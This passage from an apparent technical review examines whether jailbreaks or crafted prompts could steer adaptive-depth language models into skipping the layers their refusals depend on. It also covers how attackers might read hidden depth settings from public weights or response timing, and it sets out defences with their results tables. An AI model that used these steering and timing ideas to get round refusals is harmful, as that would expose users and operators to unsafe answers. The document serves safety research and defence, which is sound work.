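Ordinary attacks on images can also make a model compute more. Haque and Yang found that more than 45% of the CIFAR-100 pictures altered by one common attack passed at least two more exits than the originals. One attack in the DeepSloth study instead made a classifier exit earlier, so the side effect seems to depend on the attack and the model.

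Jailbreaks could plausibly make chat models exit earlier as a side effect. Many make a compliant opening more likely, and a rule such as CALM's stops computing when the most likely word is much more likely than the second most likely. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

An early exit makes no difference when the full model would have complied anyway. In Haque and Yang's tests, when an ordinary attack with full access to the original network changed the network's final label, it also changed the first exit's label more than 77% of the time. If jailbreaks behave similarly, most of those that succeed at an early exit would also succeed at full depth. The exceptions would be attacks strong enough to produce an unsafe answer at the middle layers but not at the last ones.

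### What makes steering harder

Skipping one layer usually doesn't turn a refusal into a harmful answer. It did so for only six of 176 refusals in Li and Harris's test of single layers. An attacker would normally need to find a combination of layers that matters for the request, and then a wording that makes the router skip all of them at the right tokens while preserving the request.

A mixture-of-depths block processes a fixed number of tokens, so the attacker would have to get other tokens selected in place of the ones the refusal depends on. Those may include the fixed text that the chat format adds after the request.

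Simply adding words to a prompt may not help an attacker. Suppose the block gives places to half the tokens in a prompt, so a 100-token prompt gets 50 places. Adding 100 tokens raises that to 100 places. The 50 tokens that already had places all keep them unless more than 50 of the added tokens outrank the lowest-ranked of the 50.

Steering is harder still if the model always processes the prompt at full depth, as CALM and AVERT do. When Li and Harris let FlexiDepth skip layers only in its answers, it gave only a few more harmful answers than with no skipping. A prompt written to influence which layers the model skips while answering might have a larger effect, but it could do so only through words the model hasn't written yet.

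Weak answers also limit what an attacker can gain. Suppose an attacker could set Ouro to any number of loops. Multiplying Azizi and colleagues' share of coherent answers by the unsafe-response rate among them gives the share of all plain harmful requests that got an answer both coherent and harmful:

| Model | 1 loop | 2 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 16% | 21% | 7% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 23% | 20% | 4% |
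| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 33% | 5% | 3% |

Reducing Ouro-1.4B-Thinking from two loops to one triples the unsafe-response rate among coherent answers but barely increases the number of usable harmful answers, because so many one-loop answers are incoherent. An attacker who chose the best depth for each request would do somewhat better than these figures.

An ordinary jailbreak can achieve more without changing the depth. At four loops, the character template got harmful answers to 51.5% of requests from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, counting only coherent answers, and it worked even better on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Steering would be most useful combined with a jailbreak, though on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, running one loop raised the template's success rate by only about 11 percentage points.

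A prompt might not be able to make Ouro's exit gate stop the model that early. At the earliest-stopping threshold that Azizi and colleagues tested, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking averaged 2.42 of its four loops, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking averaged 2.03, and Ouro-1.4B averaged 1.85. On plain requests, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is almost as safe at two loops as at four, so an attacker would have to reduce its depth well below the 2.03 average to gain much.

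Attackers may not need to influence FlexiDepth's router. Human-written jailbreaks that weren't designed to do so already worked about six times as often on FlexiDepth as on the full-depth Llama, so finding an even less safe path through the model may not be worth the effort.

### What makes steering easier

If a company offers a model with public weights as a service, an attacker can use their own copy to see how each prompt changes the model's path before trying it on the service. WAFFLE's altered texts lost about half their effect when moved between separately trained copies of a classifier, but an attacker with the exact weights avoids that loss.

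The operator may still use a different threshold or number of loops, which the attacker can't see, but that might not protect the service much. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Ouro, attacks built for one number of loops kept most of their effect at others.

Response times could reveal some of these hidden settings. Many chat services show each word as the model produces it, so a user can measure the delay before the first word and the time between words. SlowBERT similarly estimated a classifier's exit layer from its response times.

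Response time is a useful clue only if skipping layers saves time. FlexiDepth processed GSM8K slightly more slowly than Llama despite using fewer operations, so an attacker would learn little from its speed about which layers it skipped. An attacker could probably learn more from the speed of a looped model, because two loops take roughly half as long as four.

*Misrouter* (2026) presents attacks that influence routing in mixture-of-experts models through the prompt alone. This makes it more plausible that prompts could steer a depth router too. However, a token sent to a different expert still gets a full layer's computation, so the answer may stay more coherent than if the token had skipped the layer.

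Current exit rules have no safety check that an attacker must get past. CALM's rule measures how settled a prediction looks, FlexiDepth's router learned from general text, and Ouro's gate uses almost the same number of loops on harmful and harmless prompts. If a rule ran more layers whenever a request looked harmful, the attacker would have to disguise the harm as well as make the model run fewer layers.

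## Exit rules and routers that take safety into account

One way to protect refusals would be to run more of the model whenever a request looks harmful. Azizi and colleagues found that Ouro's exit gate doesn't already do this. At the threshold where Ouro-1.4B-Thinking stops earliest, it ran an average of 2.439 loops on harmful prompts and 2.397 on harmless ones. Across three Ouro models and every threshold, the difference was at most 0.058 loops. This is unsurprising, because the gate learned only to predict whether another loop would help with the next token.

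The gate did protect refusals in one model, Ouro-1.4B, apparently by accident. At the threshold that stops earliest, the model averaged 1.85 loops and had a refusal gap of 0.703 (before removing broken answers), almost the same as the 0.712 at full depth. Running exactly two loops on every prompt gave only 0.534. The gate probably gave extra loops to many of the prompts that needed them, whether or not they were harmful. In the other two models, the refusal gap with the gate was within about 0.04 of what a fixed depth would give for the same average number of loops.

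### Choosing depth by whether a request is harmful

Azizi and colleagues also simulated two routers with information that no real router could have. The first uses a record of how the model behaved on each prompt at every depth, and picks the shallowest depth that gave the right behaviour. On Ouro-1.4B, it reached a refusal gap of 0.896 with an average of only 1.52 loops. Some of that may be luck, because if a model behaved correctly 70% of the time at each of four depths, independently, at least one depth would be right for 99% of prompts, even if no real router could predict which.

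The second simulated router sets depth based only on whether a prompt is harmful, with one depth for all harmful prompts and another for all harmless ones. With an average budget of two loops, it did no better in any of the three models than running two loops on every prompt. With a budget of three, it improved the refusal gap by at most 0.010.

False refusals explain much of this. Suppose the router for Ouro-1.4B switches from running two loops on every prompt to running three on harmful prompts and one on harmless ones. Based on Azizi and colleagues' filtered figures, refusals of harmful prompts would rise from 71.6% to 84.6%, but refusals of harmless prompts would rise from 15.1% to 40.0%. The refusal gap would therefore fall from 0.565 to 0.446.

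They conclude that a router that predicts only harmfulness can't recover the lost safety. But more than half of their prompts were harmful, so extra loops for them used up much of the budget. Most services receive far fewer harmful requests. If 1% of requests are harmful, running four loops on those and two on the rest takes 2.02 loops on average. With perfect labels, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking would answer 3.8% of plain harmful requests harmfully, compared with 20.5% at two loops. It would refuse 6.2% of harmless requests, compared with 4.6% at full depth. A router like this could be well worth using if it could recognise harmful requests, including those an attacker has disguised.

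### How SafeDepth learns which layers to run

Li and Harris designed SafeDepth to learn from complete answers instead of a harmfulness label. They left the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct unchanged and added a router and adapters. SafeDepth can skip any of the model's 32 layers, while FlexiDepth can skip only the upper 16.

As in FlexiDepth, a skipped layer still computes the token's key and value. An adapter replaces the rest of the layer's work, which includes the query, the attention mixture and the feed-forward update:

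new state = old state + W_up × σ(W_down × normalised old state)

W_down compresses the state into a shorter list of numbers, σ is a nonlinear function, and W_up expands the list to its original length. Li and Harris first trained each adapter to imitate the layer it replaces, using

adapter loss = squared distance from the layer's real output + λ × (1 − cosine similarity to it)

The router is one small network that all the layers share. Its inputs are the token's hidden state, the layer's number, and whether the model is processing the prompt or generating the answer. It scores both running and skipping the layer, and the model does whichever scores higher.

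Training the router takes two phases. The first teaches it to save computation without damaging the text. Li and Harris trained the router and adapters together on Tulu-v2, the dataset also used to train FlexiDepth, to reduce

loss = next-token loss + a × difference from the full-depth model's predictions + b × average probability of running a layer

where a and b are constants. A strict choice between running and skipping gives training no gradient to follow. The model therefore makes the strict choice when it computes its output, but training adjusts the router as if it had blended the two options according to their probabilities.

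Nothing in this first phase rewards safety. The second phase does, but a judge's verdict applies to a whole answer, and the answer depends on thousands of routing decisions. Li and Harris find the decisions that matter by changing some of them and generating the answer again:

1. For a harmful request that got an unsafe answer, they change the routing at one layer for every prompt token and generate a new answer.
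2. If the new answer is safe, they restore the original routing and change that layer's decision for one token at a time, generating a new answer each time.
3. They keep a change only if the answer is safe, complete and free of degenerate text.
4. If no single change works, they try a limited number of combinations and keep any successful combination as a group.

A change can add or remove a layer. It alters the hidden states that follow, so the router makes all its later decisions again. The search takes a lot of computation, but SafeDepth does it during training, not when answering users. For a 100-token prompt, testing all 32 layers and then each token at one of them would require generating 132 complete answers.

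The router then learns to favour the changes that worked:

loss = −log(sum of e^score over changes that worked ÷ sum of e^score over all changes tried)

Here, a change's score is the router's own score for the new decision, or the average of those scores if the change is a group of decisions. Suppose the researchers try three changes with scores of 1, 0 and 0, and only the first makes the answer safe. The fraction is 2.72 ÷ 4.72, or 0.58, and the loss is 0.55. If training raises the first score to 3, the fraction rises to 0.91 and the loss falls to 0.09.

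An extra term preserves routes that already give safe and useful answers. The second phase updates only the router, using harmful and harmless requests from the WildJailbreak training set and maths problems from the GSM8K training set. After each update, the researchers generate new answers and search again, because the updated router may take different routes.

### How much SafeDepth helps

The first five rows show unsafe-response rates, and the last two show false-refusal rates.

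| Test set | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth | Full-depth Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.60% | 0.92% | 0.32% |
| HarmBench | 11.95% | 5.72% | 3.77% |
| WildJailbreak | 41.67% | 30.21% | 8.33% |
| JailbreakBench Attacks | 41.00% | 21.00% | 4.50% |
| HarmBench human jailbreaks | 55.44% | 25.25% | 9.00% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless part | 5.47% | 8.59% | 21.88% |
| XSTest | 12.00% | 4.00% | 4.40% |

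On human-written jailbreaks, SafeDepth closed about two thirds of the safety gap between FlexiDepth and full-depth Llama. It also made a third as many false refusals as FlexiDepth on XSTest, so it didn't become safer just by refusing more requests of every kind.

The result on WildJailbreak is much weaker, even though SafeDepth trained on requests from the same source. The percentages fit 40 unsafe answers out of 96 for FlexiDepth and 29 out of 96 for SafeDepth. If the two samples are treated as independent, a 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −2 to 25 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance. SafeDepth still gave unsafe answers more than three times as often as full-depth Llama.

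The second training phase appears to account for most of the improvement. With only the first phase, the model gave unsafe answers to 46.80% of WildJailbreak requests and refused 15.20% of XSTest's harmless questions. Adding the second phase reduced these rates to 30.21% and 4.00%, and GSM8K accuracy fell only slightly, from 67.78% to 66.64%.

Skipping layers can make a model safer on a particular prompt. SafeDepth refused the skincare and crime-novel prompts that full-depth Llama answered harmfully. Li and Harris picked these examples afterwards, so they don't show how often this happens.

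SafeDepth lost some general ability. It scored 58.79% on MMLU, compared with 66.95% for full-depth Llama and 65.52% for FlexiDepth. On TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common false beliefs, it scored 47.13% to Llama's 53.40%. Skipping lower layers, which FlexiDepth always runs, may explain the loss of knowledge, but Li and Harris didn't test this. SafeDepth scored higher than Llama on one coding test, HumanEval+ (33.41% to 31.10%).

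SafeDepth also doesn't always save computation. On WildJailbreak, it used 5.340 trillion operations per request, 35% more than Llama, because its answers were about twice as long. On GSM8K, it used 29.7% fewer than Llama, partly because its answers were shorter. With the same length adjustment as for FlexiDepth, skipping itself saved about 23% on GSM8K and 10% on WildJailbreak.

The main limitation for depth steering is that Li and Harris report no attack on SafeDepth's router. An attacker with a copy of SafeDepth could search for wording that lowers the router's scores for the layers a refusal needs. Training might make those scores harder to move, as extra training did for some of the image networks Pan and colleagues attacked. Only an attack on the router could show whether it does.

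### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

For early exit, Schuster and colleagues gave CALM's threshold a statistical guarantee. The operator collects n typical prompts, answers each one at full depth and with early exits, and scores the difference between the two answers from 0 to 1. Let R(λ) be the average difference over all the prompts the service might receive when the exit threshold is λ. The procedure chooses λ so that

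P(R(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The operator chooses the tolerance ε. Schuster and colleagues set δ, the accepted risk that the n prompts are misleading, at 5%.

CALM tries thresholds from the strictest to the loosest. For each one, it tests whether the true average difference could plausibly exceed ε. In the simplest version of the test, if the average difference in the sample is m and is below ε, then

p = e^(−2n(ε − m)²)

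and the threshold passes if p ≤ δ. CALM stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. If none passes, it runs every layer. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sample average is 0.01. With 1,000 prompts, p is 0.04 and the threshold passes. With 100 prompts, p is 0.73 and it fails.

In *Fast yet Safe*, Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024) saved more computation under the same guarantee, even with only 100 calibration examples. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, they allowed accuracy to fall by up to five percentage points and accepted a 10% risk that the calibration sample was misleading. Their image classifiers ran about 46% fewer layers on average.

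Their method assumes that a model's results get better, on average, at each later exit. That is reasonable for accuracy but doubtful for refusals. Running more of FlexiDepth's layers sometimes made its answers less safe, and in one study Ouro-1.4B was less safe at two loops than at one. CALM's test doesn't rely on this assumption, so it would be the better choice for a guarantee about refusals.

Neither paper calibrated for refusals. They measured things like summary quality and image-label accuracy. To calibrate for refusals, an operator could score the difference as 1 when the early-exit answer is harmful and the full-depth answer isn't, and 0 otherwise. Even then, an average over typical prompts could hide a complete failure. If 1% of prompts are harmful and the tolerance is 2%, a model could answer every harmful prompt and still meet the guarantee. The operator would need to calibrate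 on harmful prompts separately.

The guarantee applies only if future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, and an attacker can choose prompts that don't. Suppose an operator has shown that early exit causes a harmful answer on at most 2% of harmful prompts. An attacker can look for prompts in that 2% and send only those. They can also write prompts unlike any in the calibration set, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Adding known attacks to the calibration set helps only if future attacks resemble them.

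Jazbec and colleagues leave changes in the input distribution to future work and warn that misusing their method could create a false sense of security. A calibrated threshold better suits an operator who wants to cut costs without making the model less safe for ordinary users.

### Running the prompt at full depth and checking the answer

Operators can also run the whole prompt at full depth, as AVERT does, and skip layers only while generating the answer. This policy brought FlexiDepth's unsafe-response rate on WildJailbreak well below SafeDepth's without further training, but it more than doubled FlexiDepth's false refusals on XSTest.

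Running prompts at full depth also limits the saving. Processing the prompts took more than half of Llama's computation on WildJailbreak, judging by its computation per token. Skipping a quarter of the computation for the answers would therefore save only about 12% overall. The policy suits services with short prompts and long answers.

Self-speculative decoding with exact checking also keeps the full model's refusals, but some draft-and-check systems accept drafts that are only close to the full model's choice. Jazbec and colleagues calibrated how close drafts had to be in one such system, BiLD, using 500 German-to-English translation examples. One different word may barely affect a translation score, but a different first word can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. An operator who accepts approximate drafts should still check the first few words exactly.

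### Randomised exits

An attacker would find it harder to steer a model that chose its exits partly at random. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tried this to protect image classifiers from a different threat, attacks that change individual bits of the stored weights. These attacks often concentrate on a few important layers, so an image that exits before those layers is unaffected.

Aegis adds an exit to each internal layer. For each picture, it randomly picks three to five of the exits, and the classifier stops at the first of these that is confident enough. If none is, it uses the last one picked. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also trained the exits on simulated bit changes. The defence made the attacks five to ten times less successful and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The researchers aimed to make attacks harder and say they didn't expect to prevent them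 entirely.

Random exits would protect a model against depth steering only if the attacker had few attempts. Suppose an attack needs particular routing choices at five tokens, and each random choice suits the attacker half the time. A single attempt works about 3% of the time, but there is a 96% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works. Rewriting the prompt, which helped against WAFFLE, could also disrupt an attack that depends on exact wording, though an attacker could keep trying.

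Random exits could also make a chat model less safe without an attack. A random path through a chat model might skip layers needed for a refusal, whereas an image classifier can often give the right label from several layers. An operator could reduce this risk by choosing randomly only among paths that have passed safety tests.

### Early layers as a harm detector

Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024), in *EEG-Defender*, blocked jailbreaks by detecting harmful requests in the model's early and middle layers. For each layer, they computed two averages of the hidden states, one for harmless prompts and one for harmful prompts that the model had refused. At each of the first 24 of 32 layers, the detector checks which average a new prompt's hidden state is closer to. If it is closer to the harmful average at more than 11 layers in Llama 2, or more than 12 in Vicuna, the system gives a standard refusal.

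They tested it on ten kinds of jailbreak:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with detector | Harmless requests answered, no defence | Harmless requests answered, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87.30% | 8.40% | 95.67% | 89.00% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 27.10% | 5.70% | 94.33% | 92.33% |

PAIR attacks still succeeded 30% of the time on Vicuna and 40% on Llama 2. The tests covered only single-turn attacks, none designed to fool the detector.

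Such a detector could probably work in adaptive models too, since probes detected most harmful requests after one loop of Ouro and at layer 16 of FlexiDepth, the last layer that every token must run. The detector should read only layers that always run, because an attacker might make the model skip any others.

An operator could also use the detector to choose how many layers to run, rather than to refuse requests. The model would run every layer when a request looked harmful and skip layers otherwise, so a false alarm would add some computation instead of denying a user an answer. In FlexiDepth, the operator would decide after layer 16, before the model skips anything, but would have to wait for the whole prompt to pass through that layer.

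None of these studies tested that combination. An attacker could try to hide the harm from the detector, perhaps with the kind of added text that made Liu and colleagues' probes less reliable. Even a perfect detector would restore only the refusals the model makes at full depth, so ordinary jailbreaks would still work.

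## Training a model to refuse at every depth

An attacker gains nothing from changing a model's depth if the model refuses harmful requests equally well at every depth. Some researchers have tried to train models that way, instead of relying on a router to choose a safe path. Most of this work is on looped models, which have few depths to cover.

### Why training at full depth can miss the other depths

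Standard safety training rewards refusals only at full depth. In a looped model, the updated weights run in every loop, so training also changes what the model would answer after one loop. But models that behave identically at full depth can behave very differently when stopped earlier.

Suppose a model with four loops keeps a refusal score, and refuses if the score is at least 1 when it stops. Training at loop four could produce either of these made-up models:

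| Model | Request | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| A | Harmless | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| B | Harmful | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| B | Harmless | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With four loops, both models refuse the harmful request and answer the harmless one. With fewer loops, model A answers the harmful request. Model B still refuses it, but with only one loop it also refuses the harmless request.

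Azizi and colleagues saw both patterns after standard training. Huginn behaved like model A, giving harmful answers more often at two or four loops than at 32, while Ouro-1.4B behaved like model B. Their explanation is that training at one depth only requires the refusal direction to exist at that depth.

### Training at random depths

To test this explanation, Azizi and colleagues trained Ouro-1.4B on the same examples in three ways. They used 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, 600 ordinary instructions and 600 maths problems with worked solutions. The worked solutions kept the model from learning to answer everything in one line, which would have lowered its maths score for reasons unrelated to depth. The original weights stayed frozen, and training changed only small added matrices, a method called LoRA. The three versions differed in which loops the loss measured:

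- *Final-loop loss*, the standard choice, uses only the prediction after loop four.
- *Exit-gate mixture* uses all four loops, weighted by the exit gate's probability of stopping at each.
- *Random-loop loss* picks one of the four loops at random for each example.

| Training | Loops | Unsafe-response rate | Harmless requests refused | Refusal gap | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 1 | 0.270 | 0.400 | 0.264 | 0.433 |
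| Final-loop | 1 | 0.009 | 0.865 | 0.118 | 0.317 |
| Exit-gate mixture | 1 | 0.009 | 0.926 | 0.066 | 0.317 |
| Random-loop | 1 | 0.008 | 0.585 | 0.399 | 0.300 |
| None (released model) | 2 | 0.236 | 0.151 | 0.565 | 0.700 |
| Final-loop | 2 | 0.012 | 0.449 | 0.539 | 0.617 |
| Exit-gate mixture | 2 | 0.012 | 0.373 | 0.612 | 0.675 |
| Random-loop | 2 | 0.012 | 0.275 | 0.701 | 0.667 |
| None (released model) | 4 | 0.079 | 0.150 | 0.737 | 0.783 |
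| Final-loop | 4 | 0.004 | 0.236 | 0.741 | 0.800 |
| Exit-gate mixture | 4 | 0.012 | 0.236 | 0.737 | 0.842 |
| Random-loop | 4 | 0.015 | 0.176 | 0.797 | 0.783 |

At one loop, all three methods prevent harmful answers equally well, but the standard method does so by refusing 86.5% of harmless requests as well. It also leaves the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones than it was before training. Random-loop training gives a refusal gap more than three times as large as the standard method's (0.399 against 0.118).

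The exit-gate mixture probably fails at one loop because the gate gives that loop little weight. At an exit threshold of 0.1, the released model often ran past loop one, so the gate must often assign a probability below 10% to stopping there.

Even after random-loop training, the model refuses more than half of harmless requests at one loop, so few operators would want to run it at that setting. Adding 700 more harmless examples to the training data helped only a little, whether or not the examples looked dangerous. At two loops, a more realistic setting, random-loop training cut harmful answers from 23.6% to 1.2% but raised false refusals from 15.1% to 27.5%.

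The one-loop result is reliable. When Azizi and colleagues repeated the training from three random starting points, the refusal gap at one loop ranged from 0.371 to 0.520 with the random-loop loss and from 0.024 to 0.118 with the final-loop loss. At two loops the ranges overlap slightly, so the advantage is less certain. At full depth, the model from the main run solved 94 of 120 maths problems, the same number as the released model. The three runs averaged 90, a difference small enough to be chance.

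On Huginn, random-loop training kept the unsafe-response rate at or below 0.040 at every depth tested from 1 to 32 loops, whereas standard training left it at 0.194 at four loops. From four loops up, the gap between the model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was smaller than after standard training (0.379 against 0.453 at four loops), although it gave no more harmful answers, so it was probably refusing more harmless requests. At one loop the gap was 0.003, which means the model barely distinguished between the two.

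The training used only plain harmful prompts, so Azizi and colleagues also tested Ouro-1.4B with two of their jailbreak templates. The table shows the highest unsafe-response rate across all loop counts.

| Template | Released model | Final-loop training | Random-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourages refusal openings | 0.354 | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| Fictional character | 0.721 | 0.155 | 0.233 |

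Both kinds of training carried over to the templates. Standard training did slightly better, but with at most 100 prompts per setting, the difference could be due to chance. The random-loop model again made fewer false refusals. With the character template at full depth, it refused 37.6% of harmless requests, compared with 53.8% after standard training and 13.4% before either kind of training. The researchers did not try automated searches such as GCG against either version.

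### How SafeBridge works

Wang and colleagues tested their method, SafeBridge, with automated attacks. SafeBridge has five parts and trains Ouro at loops two, three and four together.

*Depth-specific adjustment.* All loops share the same weights, so an update that makes loop four safer also changes loops two and three. SafeBridge gives each of the three trained loops its own small correction after every layer:

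adjusted output = output × (1 + tanh a) + b

Here a and b are trained lists of numbers, one pair for each layer and loop. The multiplier always lies between 0 and 2. Both lists start at zero, so the correction has no effect until training changes them.

Because loop two had been relatively safe in earlier tests, SafeBridge adds a trained proportion of the state after that loop to the state after later loops. It does this after loops three and four in the smaller model, and only after loop three in the larger one.

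*Safety labels.* Preference training ranks two answers but ignores whether either is safe. If both are unsafe, it still favours the better one over the other. SafeBridge adds a penalty for each answer:

penalty = log(1 + e^(1 − sβr))

The label s is 1 for a safe answer and −1 for an unsafe one. As in ordinary preference training, r measures how much more likely the answer has become, and β is a constant, here 0.1. For an unsafe answer, the penalty is 2.13 when r is 10 and 0.69 when r is −10. These penalties get 85% of the weight in each loop's loss, and the usual preference loss gets 15%.

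*Extra weight on the weakest depth.* An ordinary average can hide one bad loop, so SafeBridge also uses a smooth version of the maximum:

smooth maximum = 0.1 × log(average of e^(loss/0.1))

If three loops have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, their ordinary average is 0.47 and their smooth maximum is 0.79. Training on the smooth maximum alone would put nearly all the pressure to improve on the loop with the loss of 0.9. SafeBridge weights the smooth maximum and the ordinary average equally, which keeps some pressure on every trained loop.

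*Consistency between depths.* A final term penalises the model if an answer's safety score, sβr, falls from one trained loop to the next. It treats the earlier score as fixed, so the model can reduce the penalty only by raising the later one.

### How much SafeBridge helps

Wang and colleagues compared SafeBridge with direct preference optimisation (DPO) at loop four, and with LoopDPO, which averages the DPO loss over four loops. All three started from the same fine-tuned model. The table shows the percentage of answers judged harmful, averaged over the four loop counts. In the last three rows, each attack has four versions, each built for a different number of loops, and the attack counts as a success if any version works.

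| Prompts | 1.4B, DPO | 1.4B, LoopDPO | 1.4B, SafeBridge | 2.6B, DPO | 2.6B, LoopDPO | 2.6B, SafeBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17.73 | 19.55 | 3.88 | 37.35 | 39.37 | 5.01 |
| All attacks | 21.06 | 21.89 | 4.56 | 44.93 | 45.19 | 9.85 |
| GCG, any version | 41.72 | 44.20 | 14.96 | 72.94 | 70.79 | 26.34 |
| AutoDAN, any version | 47.75 | 48.95 | 12.34 | 72.08 | 72.90 | 24.67 |
| PAIR, any version | 43.36 | 44.19 | 8.39 | 87.22 | 87.52 | 24.25 |

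SafeBridge cut overall attack success by more than three quarters in both models. An attacker who can try all four versions still succeeds much more often than one limited to a single version, but the extra attempts alone could explain that, as with the released models.

Wang and colleagues made one collection of these attacks for each model size and reused it on every trained version, so the attacks were not designed to beat SafeBridge. An attacker with a copy of the SafeBridge model could search for new attacks on it and would probably do better than these figures suggest.

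SafeBridge also leaves a weak point at one loop, which it doesn't train directly. The smaller model gave harmful answers to 14.96% of plain requests at one loop, compared with at most 0.30% at two, three or four loops. For the larger model, the figures are 16.66% and at most 1.50%. An attacker who could make either model stop after one loop would therefore get harmful answers much more often. Random-loop training didn't have this weakness for plain requests, though its low rate of harmful answers at one loop came with many false refusals.

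False refusals also account for some of SafeBridge's apparent safety at two loops, where the smaller model refused 51.6% of XSTest's harmless questions. The result at the full four loops is more convincing. There, attacks on the smaller model succeeded 4.16% of the time with SafeBridge, compared with 35.44% after DPO and 61.10% for the released model, and the SafeBridge model refused only 6.0% of XSTest's harmless questions. On OR-Bench-Hard, a second test of false refusals, it refused 14.10% of harmless prompts, compared with 10.08% for the released model. Its full-depth GSM8K score was 80.82%, slightly above the released model's 78.17%, but the study doesn't measure ability at fewer loops.

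To find out which parts matter, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested the smaller model on JailbreakBench. Average attack success was 4.40% with every part in place. It rose to 20.83% without the safety labels and to 15.35% without the depth-specific adjustments. Removing any other part raised it to at most 9.13%.

The safety labels have nothing to do with depth, so SafeBridge's success may owe as much to better training data as to training at several loops. However, SafeDPO, which uses the same labels but trains only at loop four, did barely better than DPO, with 20.85% overall attack success on the smaller model. The labels may be effective only when the model is trained at several loops. The comparison is imperfect because SafeDPO discards pairs in which both answers are unsafe, while SafeBridge keeps them and trains the model to avoid both answers.

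### Why averaging over depths failed for one team

LoopDPO did no better overall than training only at loop four, yet random-loop training clearly helped. This is surprising because the two methods spread training over the loops in nearly the same way. If training picks each of four loops a quarter of the time, the expected loss is

¼ × (loss at loop 1 + loss at loop 2 + loss at loop 3 + loss at loop 4)

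which is the average that LoopDPO uses. The difference must therefore lie mainly in what the teams trained the models to do, or in how they measured success.

The two studies used very different training examples. Azizi and colleagues trained the model on 1,200 refusals to harmful prompts, while few pairs in Wang and colleagues' preference data set a safe answer against an unsafe one. Even at loop four, DPO on this preference data lowered overall attack success only from 23.77% to 21.06% on the smaller model and from 45.90% to 44.93% on the larger one. Averaging such a weak training signal over four loops couldn't be expected to achieve much.

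The measures also differed. On Ouro, random-loop training didn't reduce harmful answers at one loop any further than standard training did, but the model refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison of LoopDPO with DPO covers only harmful answers. The study gives no false-refusal rates for LoopDPO, so averaging might have reduced false refusals without this showing in the results. On Huginn, though, random-loop training did reduce harmful answers, so false refusals can't be the whole explanation.

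The most likely explanation is that covering every depth helps when the training examples teach refusal clearly. Training Ouro on Azizi and colleagues' refusals with the loss averaged over all four loops would test this. If that worked as well as picking loops at random, the preference data would probably be why LoopDPO failed.

### Training for exits in an image encoder

*Layer-wise Alignment*, which reported that taking picture vectors from unusual encoder layers weakens refusals, also describes a repair. The method adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely while limiting how much the model changes at each step. In the layer-wise version, LLaVA-1.5 writes its answers using picture vectors from a chosen early exit instead of the usual layer. Training updates only the language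 model and leaves the image encoder frozen.

The table shows unsafe-response rates as judged by Llama Guard, averaged over the encoder's exits.

| Test set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own text and picture pairs | 64.62% | 37.96% |
| Requests held out from the training collection | 50.58% | 10.50% |
| AdvBench requests with everyday photographs | 62.68% | 42.42% |

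Average accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures fell only slightly, from 48.73% to 48.23%. The improvement was largest on requests from the same collection as the training examples, which suggests that much of it didn't generalise. The earliest exits remained the worst on AdvBench requests, at 67.89%, although Llama Guard tends to overestimate harm there.

Layer-wise PPO trains for one exit at a time. An operator whose encoder could stop at many layers would need either a separate version of the language model for each exit or a method that trains for all exits together. The researchers leave such a method to future work.

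### Models that can skip any layer

Random-depth training should be easy to adapt to early exit, because a model with 32 layers has at most 32 places to stop. Developers could pick one at random for each training example, though nobody seems to have tested whether this preserves refusals. Layer skipping is much harder to cover, because every optional layer doubles the number of paths. FlexiDepth's 16 optional layers give 2¹⁶ paths for each token, and some other designs have even more:

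| Model | What varies | Possible paths |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro | Number of loops | 4 |
| FlexiDepth | 16 optional layers, for each token | 65,536 |
| *LayerRoute* | 24 optional layers, for the whole input | 16,777,216 |
| SafeDepth | 32 optional layers, for each token | About 4.3 billion |

FlexiDepth chooses a route for each token, so a 100-token prompt has 65,536^100 possible routes (a 482-digit number), and training can only sample from them.

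Training on a sample of paths could still be enough if refusals depend on small groups of layers. Azizi and colleagues made two passes over 2,400 examples, choosing a depth at random each time, which gives 4,800 choices. If a developer trained FlexiDepth on the same number of examples, with one random path per example and each optional layer skipped half the time, the model would see at most 7% of the 65,536 paths. But any particular pair of layers would be skipped together about 1,200 times, and any particular five about 150 times. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) mentions earlier training that prepared models to run with arbitrary layers missing, but that training was meant to preserve general performance, not refusals.

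Choosing paths evenly would also train the model mostly on paths it rarely takes. Evenly chosen paths skip eight layers on average, and only about 4% skip four or fewer. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (AVERT, 2026) found that FlexiDepth skips about 3.5 layers when answering everyday instructions. Routers can also skip the same layers consistently. In a translation test with Llama-3-8B, *FiRST* always skipped layers 7, 8, 9 and 21, sometimes skipped layer 18, and never skipped the earliest layers or the last few.

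Developers could therefore sample mostly from paths their router takes on ordinary prompts. That would protect ordinary users well, but an attacker would look for inputs that push the router onto unusual paths. Training needs to include some of those paths too, and no practical sample can include them all.

Testing has the same limit. If a model refuses a harmful request on 1,000 randomly chosen paths out of 65,536, the tester can be 95% confident that it would comply on no more than about 0.3% of all paths, which could still be about 196 paths. That is a good result for an operator worried about accidents, but an attacker needs only one unsafe path, provided some wording of the request can make the router take it.

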